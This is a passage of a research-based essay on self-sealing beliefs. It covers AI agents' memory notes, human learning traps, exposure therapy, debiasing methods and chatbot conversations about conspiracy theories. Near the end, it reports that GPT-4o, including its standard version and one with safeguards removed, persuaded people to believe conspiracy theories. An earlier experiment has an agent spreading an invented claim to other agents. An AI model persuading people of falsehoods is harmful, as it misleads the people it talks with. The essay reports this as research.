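Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting old notes did the most damage, but their figures suggest that seeing those notes did more. When the model could only add notes, its accuracy was 7 points higher than when it could also rewrite them. Hiding the old notes raised accuracy by another 20 points. One explanation is that the model interpreted each new solution to fit what it had already written. If so, it did what the frightened neighbour does when she takes every ambiguous stare as support for her current opinion.

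More capable models don't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their notes, which they could inspect, revise and delete. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without notes, 80% at its best with them, and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped, but less than before.

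### Correcting the room but not the pot

An agent may correct one error in its notes but leave a neighbouring one in place. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed the notes of a small language model during a simulated science task. After each step, the model wrote a new summary from its previous summary, its last action and its latest observation. At one point the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty.

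The next summary gave the right room but still listed something in the pot. That error remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared. The model never explicitly corrected it. Meanwhile, the mistake about the room came back.

The belief about the pot was resistant, because the model received the evidence but didn't use it. Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. They also added four goals to the model's training. Two of them raised its task scores, but the researchers didn't check whether they made the model quicker to drop false claims.

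### Feedback that can't be recognised as bad

In the pot example, the observation was accurate. An agent has a harder problem when some of its feedback is misleading but isn't marked as such. For example, a timeout from a busy service looks the same as a timeout from a broken one.

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in learners that change their weights. They argue that a learner relying only on immediate signals, such as its latest reward or error, can settle on a false belief and never recover, even while it performs well. Such a learner can't distinguish a misleading experience from a rare but genuine one, and its beliefs affect what it does and therefore what it experiences next.

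Their remedy is to give each experience a trust score between 0 and 1 and multiply its effect on learning by that score. The score changes slowly and depends on how consistent the learner's internal responses have been. In one test, trust fell while the researchers corrupted the rewards, then gradually recovered once the rewards were reliable again. In another, a classifier regained its accuracy after early misleading data, but its internal signals still showed the effects, so good accuracy doesn't prove that a learner has recovered from a false lesson.

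Consistency is an imperfect guide to truth, though. The overconfident manager settled on an opinion of her assistant that made nothing he did surprising, so a measure like this might have led her to trust her experience. The researchers don't claim that their method works when a learner's internal signals contain no information about the quality of its feedback. It is also unclear how well the results apply to agents that learn by writing notes.

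### Can one predict how a model will change its mind?

Researchers can test how a language model updates its beliefs without knowing the right answers. They ask it for a probability, let it think or read about the question, ask again, and check whether the first answer predicts the change. It shouldn't, because a Bayesian can't predict which way new evidence will move her.

Suppose a model that starts at 70% ends at 76% on average, and one that starts at 30% ends at 24%. The model's updates are *entrenched*, meaning it tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. Random error in the first answers would produce the opposite pattern because of regression to the mean.

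Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and their colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025, using forecasts, questions about values and reviews of academic papers, and found entrenchment across many models and settings. The models were reasoning about questions rather than learning from the results of their actions, so the finding doesn't show that stored lessons become entrenched in the same way. But a model with this tendency would be bad at evaluating its own notes.

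In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give up a false claim when its source stops promoting it. One agent promoted an invented claim to five others, which could exchange messages, keep private notes and search a simulated web. After the promoter stopped, the share of agents that accepted the claim changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds.

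That isn't necessarily entrenchment, because the other agents kept finding apparent support in articles still on the web, written by the promoter and by agents it had convinced. They also responded to contrary evidence. At the end, 84% accepted the claim when there was no correction, 57% when the researchers added articles refuting it, and 28% when they sent a correction to every agent. These agents learned the claim from a liar, so the experiment is about how false beliefs last, not how agents misread feedback.

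### Three ways to store experience

The simplest remedy is to keep the raw records. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-5.4 was right 77% of the time with raw solutions and 43% with notes that it kept rewriting. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or summarise their records kept most of them raw and wrote few lessons, and they generally did better than agents that had to summarise in every round. These results fit the formal models in which people store a conclusion and lose the observation behind it.

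But raw records pile up, and a model can read only so much before each task. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping raw records but think agents will eventually need to summarise them. Raw records also can't make up for experience the agent never had. If it has searched the cabinets before every task, its records won't show what happens when it skips the search.

Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep records of past tasks but not the rules drawn from them. For each new task, their agent retrieves a few similar records. It can use them as they are or have the model write guidance from them, which it discards after the task. Writing temporary guidance beat using raw records alone in all nine combinations of model and task, with about the same number of model calls. Wrong guidance can't stay in memory and mislead the agent again, but it can still affect the record of the task it was written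 for, and the agent may repeat the error when it retrieves that record.

An agent that discards every rule also has to work out the good ones again. Agent 2's knowledge about the rock was worth four extra towers, and rediscovering it every hour would be wasteful. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, check each rule before an agent stored it. On shopping tasks, this raised the success rate of agents that relied on stored rules from 39% to 46%. But when the researchers gave the approved rules to agents that otherwise discarded their guidance, the success rate fell from 56% to 44%.

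Liao and colleagues instead store several explanations, each with its own confidence score. When an observation supports an explanation with strength *s*, its score rises from *p* to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

with a maximum of 0.99. When an observation supports a rival explanation, the score drops to 0.25. The agent sees the alternatives and their scores when it decides what to do.

On household tasks, agents with this memory succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 29% when they kept only the most likely explanation. When they could see the alternatives but not the scores, they succeeded 52% of the time, so most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives.

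The scores can mislead, and Liao and colleagues say they are not calibrated probabilities. Suppose the agent gives "the service is broken" a score of 0.7 and treats each further timeout as evidence of strength 0.5. After five more timeouts the score will reach 0.99, even if the agent made all five calls within a minute and couldn't tell from them whether the service was broken or busy. But a single successful call would bring the score down to 0.25.

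The researchers also tested whether an agent could correct false entries in its memory. They found 102 seriously flawed entries and gave the agent a mixture of accurate and misleading observations about each. The agent corrected nearly twice as many entries when its memory kept alternative conclusions as when it kept only one.

However, the agent didn't have to find those observations itself. In the main experiment, too, the researchers built the memory from expert demonstrations before the agent began its tasks. They showed that an agent with this kind of memory makes better use of corrective evidence, but not that the memory leads it to look for any. An agent that sees "broken, 0.6" beside "busy, 0.4" has a reason to call the service again, but the experiments didn't test whether it would.

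## What gets an agent out of a self-sealing belief?

An AI agent that has wrongly recorded a busy service as broken could correct the mistake by calling it again later, but it won't if it follows its own note. Self-sealing beliefs often keep people, too, from doing what would correct them. A remedy can show people outcomes they would otherwise miss, get them to change what they do, or give them another explanation to compare with their own.

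### Watching another player

In the bee game, a trapped player avoids all spotted bees, including the harmless ones with two legs. In 2023, Ostrowski and colleagues repeated Rich and Gureckis's first experiment on this trap and got much the same result.

This trap is harder to prevent. In 2015 Rich and Gureckis used a computer model to look for changes to the game that would stop players from narrowing their attention to one feature. In 2018 they tried several changes on people. They gave each bee distinctive features, made the payoffs partly random, and hid some features from view. According to Hayes and colleagues, the trap stayed as common, or players learned so badly that they couldn't identify any feature that predicted a sting. *The role of attentional processes* reports more success from changing which features stood out, but this affects how many people fall into the trap and doesn't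 help them get out.

Hayes and colleagues studied people who were already trapped. In their first experiment, 174 people played four rounds of 16 bees, and 56 of them settled on a one-feature rule. Everyone then watched another player, actually a program, make 32 choices. They didn't see what those choices earned, and the instructions said that watching might or might not help. They then played four more rounds.

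Nearly 40% of the trapped players who watched someone use the right rule switched to it. Of those who watched someone use the same wrong rule they were using, 93% kept it. The experiment had no group that watched nobody, but in an earlier study fewer than 5% of trapped players escaped through further practice alone. All the players who had already found the right rule kept it, even after watching someone use a wrong one.

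This suggests that people weren't simply copying. A player with the right rule has already tried the bees that the other player avoids and knows they are harmless. A trapped player knows nothing about the bees she avoids, so she can learn from someone else's choices. Even a modest chance that those bees are harmless makes one worth trying when many bees are still to come. Trapped players who had watched someone use the right rule approached 64% of the bees in the later rounds, compared with 50% for those who had watched someone use their own rule.

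Players who had not settled on a rule were easier to sway, and about half of them adopted whichever rule they had watched, right or wrong. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, 2025) makes the general point that other people's theories affect what a learner explores, which can keep a useless theory going.

### Learning from someone who is also wrong

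A trapped player could also escape by watching someone with a different wrong rule, because the two rules together contain the answer:

| | Avoids spotted bees | Avoids six-legged bees | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, two legs | Approach | Approach | Approach |
| Striped, six legs | Approach | Avoid | Approach |
| Spotted, two legs | Avoid | Approach | Approach |
| Spotted, six legs | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |

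The dangerous bees are the only ones that both players avoid. When Hayes and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, around 30% of the trapped players found the right rule.

Budiono and colleagues had mixed results from pairing players. They first paired real players with each other, but only seven trapped players got a partner with the right rule, and one of the seven escaped. When they used programs as partners, a third of the 25 trapped players with an optimal partner escaped, compared with none of the 19 who played on alone. With a partner who had a different wrong rule, fewer than 10% escaped.

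Hayes and colleagues think their players learned more than those in the experiments by Budiono and colleagues because they saw many of their partner's choices in a row, which made the rule easier to work out. Budiono's players saw one choice at a time, in between their own. But the two teams found similar results for optimal partners, and their results differ mainly in how much people learned from a partner who was also wrong.

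In a third experiment, Budiono and colleagues told players their partner's rule in words. The share who escaped rose to 80% with an optimal partner and to over 30% with a partner who had a different wrong rule. But more than 15% of the players with the wrong partner swapped their own wrong rule for his, even though they had already met harmless bees that they would have to avoid under the new rule. Others may have ignored this partner because he avoided half of the harmless bees they knew about and so seemed incompetent.

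*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which most trapped players stayed trapped even after watching a partner play optimally. It concludes that the main obstacle is working out the partner's rule. So hearing why others act differently may help a trapped person more than seeing that they do.

### Leaving out the remedy

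The woman who treats every cold could leave some untreated. She had become 89% confident in her remedy after five recoveries, because she assumed only half of her colds would have cleared up without it. Suppose she now leaves eight colds untreated and they all clear up. If her assumption were right, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so she should raise her estimate of how many colds clear up untreated from half to something like 95%. Each of her five treated recoveries then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2. When she recalculates from her original 20% confidence in the remedy, she gets only 24%.

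She could toss a coin at the start of each cold to decide whether to treat it. She shouldn't decide by how bad the cold is, because if she leaves only her mildest colds untreated, they will clear up quickly and make the remedy look harmful.

People rarely do this unprompted, because they want to get better, not to run a test. Matute and colleagues describe an attempt to teach the habit to teenagers. The researchers staged a demonstration of a miracle product, actually a piece of ordinary ferrite, that supposedly improved physical and mental abilities. The teenagers tried it in several exercises and came to believe in it. The researchers then revealed the trick and taught a seminar on how to test such claims. In the standard drug experiment afterwards, these students gave the useless drug less often and judged it less effective than untrained students did.

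The researchers suspect that being fooled made the students more ready to learn, but they didn't test the trick and the seminar separately. The experiment also doesn't show whether the students later tested remedies in their own lives.

Advice to act less can backfire when the outcome is unwelcome. Matute and colleagues report an experiment in which an unpleasant outcome seemed to follow people's actions. Telling people to act less often, and warning them about other possible causes, strengthened their illusion of control. Someone who thinks row 13 brings bad luck already avoids it, so she should sit there more often. In general, people need to experience more of whichever kind of case they have been avoiding.

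### Giving up the precaution

The walker with the whistle has the same problem as the woman with the remedy. After ten calm meetings with the dog, the walker was still 88% sure that it was dangerous. If she leaves the whistle at home and has ten more calm meetings, her confidence should fall to about 1%.

Therapists call this approach *exposure with response prevention*. The patient enters the situation she fears without doing what she usually does to stay safe. Moutoussis and colleagues note that it is the first-line treatment in England for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention* (Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2005) tested it with 122 adults. It helped 62% of the patients assigned to it, compared with 42% for the drug clomipramine and 8% for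 a placebo pill. The trial measured symptoms, so it doesn't show how much the patients' beliefs changed.

Treatment may not have to remove all of the fear. In a simulation that Moutoussis and colleagues describe, a learner had been avoiding a place that was no longer dangerous. Blocking its escape for a while removed only part of its fear, but that was enough to make it visit the place more often. It then lost the rest of its fear through ordinary experience there.

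Therapists also use *behavioural experiments*, in which a patient rates how strongly she holds a belief, collects evidence, and compares it with what she expected. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of a woman who avoided coffee shops because she thought all the customers were very well dressed and would mock her clothes. She stood outside one for an hour, where nobody could see her, and wrote down what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and she said that this alone gave her the courage to start going in. She was able to test her belief about how customers dressed without risking the mockery she feared.

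### Does flooding fail?

In *flooding*, a patient faces what she fears most from the start instead of working up to it. Alexander wrote that flooding didn't really work, and he proposed his theory of trapped priors partly to explain why.

The trials mostly contradict him. *Flooding versus Desensitization in the Treatment of Phobic Patients* (Marks, Boulougouris and Marset, 1971) compared flooding with a gradual treatment in 16 patients, who received both in different orders, and found that flooding helped more. *Specific and Non-Specific Factors in Behaviour Therapy* (Gelder, Bancroft and colleagues, 1973) found that the two kinds of treatment worked about equally well. *Long-Term Efficacy of Ungraded versus Graded Massed Exposure in Agoraphobics* (Feigenbaum, 1988) compared them in 48 people who were afraid of situations such as being in crowds or on buses. Five years later, 76% of those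 who had started with the situations they feared most said they were free of symptoms, compared with 35% of those who had started with the easiest.

These trials are old and small, and their patients agreed to the treatment and had a therapist to guide them. Someone locked in with a dog against her will, and let out while still panicking, might well get worse. Many patients also refuse flooding or find it too unpleasant, which is a good reason to prefer gradual exposure. But if flooding usually makes people less afraid, as it did in these trials, Alexander's theory has less to explain.

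### Why a fear can return

A fear that has faded in treatment sometimes comes back. *Treatment Context and Return of Fear in Spider Phobia* (Mystkowski, Craske and Echiverri, 2002) found that more fear returned when people met a spider somewhere other than where they had been treated.

Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some patients credit the therapy for their safety. Suppose that before treatment, the walker thinks there is a 70% chance that dogs are dangerous, a 20% chance that they are harmless, and a 10% chance that they are harmless only when a therapist is there. As before, a dangerous dog is calm in 50% of meetings and a harmless dog in 95%.

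| | Before | After ten calm meetings with the therapist | After ten more alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Harmless | 20% | 66% | 99.9% |
| Harmless only with the therapist | 10% | 33% | 0.1% |

At the end of treatment, she is almost certain that she is safe in the clinic, but she still sees a one in three chance that dogs are dangerous when she is alone. More sessions with the therapist can't change this, because the therapist has taken the place of the whistle. Therapists therefore ask patients to practise in their ordinary lives, though Moutoussis and colleagues think therapists could do this more systematically.

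Reassurance might cause a similar problem. *Simulating the computational mechanisms of cognitive and behavioral psychotherapeutic interventions* (Smith, Moutoussis and Bilek, 2021) models a person with a spider phobia who has both conscious beliefs about danger and automatic expectations of harm. If therapy first convinced the simulated patient that spiders were safe, the patient relied on that conviction during exposure. The automatic expectations changed little, so the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. If therapy only made the patient less sure that spiders were dangerous, and reduced the influence of such thoughts on behaviour, exposure changed the automatic expectations too. Smith and colleagues predict that patients treated this second way will relapse less often, but a simulation can't establish this.

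### Considering the opposite

Extra evidence is less useful to someone who judges it by whether she likes its conclusion. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the 1979 death-penalty experiment with two new sets of instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

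The instruction to be unbiased made little difference. Students who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study that supported their own side, and no longer said that their opinions had become more extreme. The change in how they rated the studies is better evidence than what they said about their opinions, which is hard to interpret because such reports proved unreliable in later experiments.

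Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. The other instruction gives them a specific comparison to make. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study because it compared different states has to ask whether she would have raised the same objection if the study had found a deterrent effect.

Asking people to consider alternatives can fail if they find the alternatives hard to imagine. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that its outcome was predictable all along. They asked some people to list two ways the event could have turned out differently and others to list ten. People who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled to think of that many and took this as a sign that the real outcome had been likely.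 Asking a believer for one or two good alternatives is probably better than asking for a long list.

### Explaining how a policy works

Another method is to ask people to explain their own view in detail. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as sanctions on Iran would work. The participants then said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have this effect.

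The change in opinions has not replicated well. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three replications with more than 1,000 people in total. Participants again realised they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their opinions were no more moderate.

This is less surprising because someone who finds that she can't explain how sanctions work has learned something about her own understanding, but little about sanctions. She may also support them because she trusts the experts who recommend them, and never thought she could explain the details herself. In the firefighter experiments, people who wrote an explanation held on to a false belief more firmly, but they were explaining why a pattern made sense rather than trying to spell out each step of a policy.

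### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the theory with evidence against their specific reasons. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

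Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A person who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically have ended at about 64. Most participants still leaned towards the theory, but about a quarter dropped below the midpoint of the scale.

Later work helps explain the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied what the model was allowed to do and found that it had to present facts and evidence to change people's minds. *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The persuasion therefore doesn't seem to depend on people seeing a machine as neutral.

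These results suggest that many people keep believing conspiracy theories more because they haven't heard a good rebuttal than because they would reject one. A believer may have heard dozens of arguments for a theory but never a detailed reply to the one that convinced her. Friends who think the theory is silly seldom know enough to answer it. Outside a study, however, someone who suspects that AI companies are part of the plot may never start such a conversation.

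Conversation with an AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive in promoting the theories, and a later conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Someone persuaded by a good argument therefore still needs a way to check its facts.

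### Fresh eyes and looser priors

An outsider who doesn't share the believer's history can help only if they also see different evidence or know a different explanation. In experiments by Matute and colleagues, observers overrated a useless drug about as much as the people who gave it, although the researchers recommend asking neutral observers for help.

The evidence for bringing in new people is better when the problem is an old decision that someone wants to defend. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks that replaced senior managers were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans. New managers had less reason to defend those loans, although some banks may have replaced their managers because they were already preparing to deal with the losses.

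Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019), in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, propose that psychedelic drugs temporarily weaken strong priors, so new experience has more influence. Alexander suggested this might release a trapped prior. Both ideas are speculative. Feeling less depressed after taking a drug doesn't show that someone's beliefs have become more accurate. A weaker prior would also make them more open to misleading experiences as well as accurate ones.

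### When the remedy doesn't fit

Remedies that work usually give people a case in which the false belief and the truth predict different results, such as the harmless spotted bees, the untreated colds and the walks without a whistle. The believer also has to interpret the result correctly and have a better explanation available. Telling people about belief perseverance, or giving them another cause for a fire, can supply that explanation. An AI agent can keep raw records so that it can reinterpret old results.

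A remedy that supplies only one of these things may fail. Exposure shows an anxious person what happens in the situations she has been avoiding, but it could make her worse if she sees many of the outcomes as near misses. Suppose, as before, that each ordinary visit to a coffee shop multiplies her odds of danger by 0.8 and each supposed near miss doubles them. If she starts out 10% sure that the place is dangerous and sees half of her visits as near misses, ten harmless visits will leave her 54% sure. Writing down beforehand what counts as a near miss would help, because she couldn't later count feeling anxious as one.

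For the students who rated the useless drug, seeing more patients helped less than being asked repeatedly about recovery without the drug. Another negative trial won't help a woman who believes in an all-powerful plot. She and a sceptic would have to agree in advance on an observation that would be less likely if the plot were real.

To escape her false belief, the overconfident manager needs both new evidence, which she gets by giving her assistant more freedom, and a new explanation, which is that she might have been wrong about herself. If a colleague tells her that she overrates herself and underrates her assistant, her usual results fit this explanation as well as her own, so they give her no reason to accept it. If she instead gives the assistant more freedom without doubting herself, output will be much better than she expected, but she can decide that he has improved a little and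 still think him worse than he is. She will then cut his freedom again, and her opinion of him will sink back to where it was.
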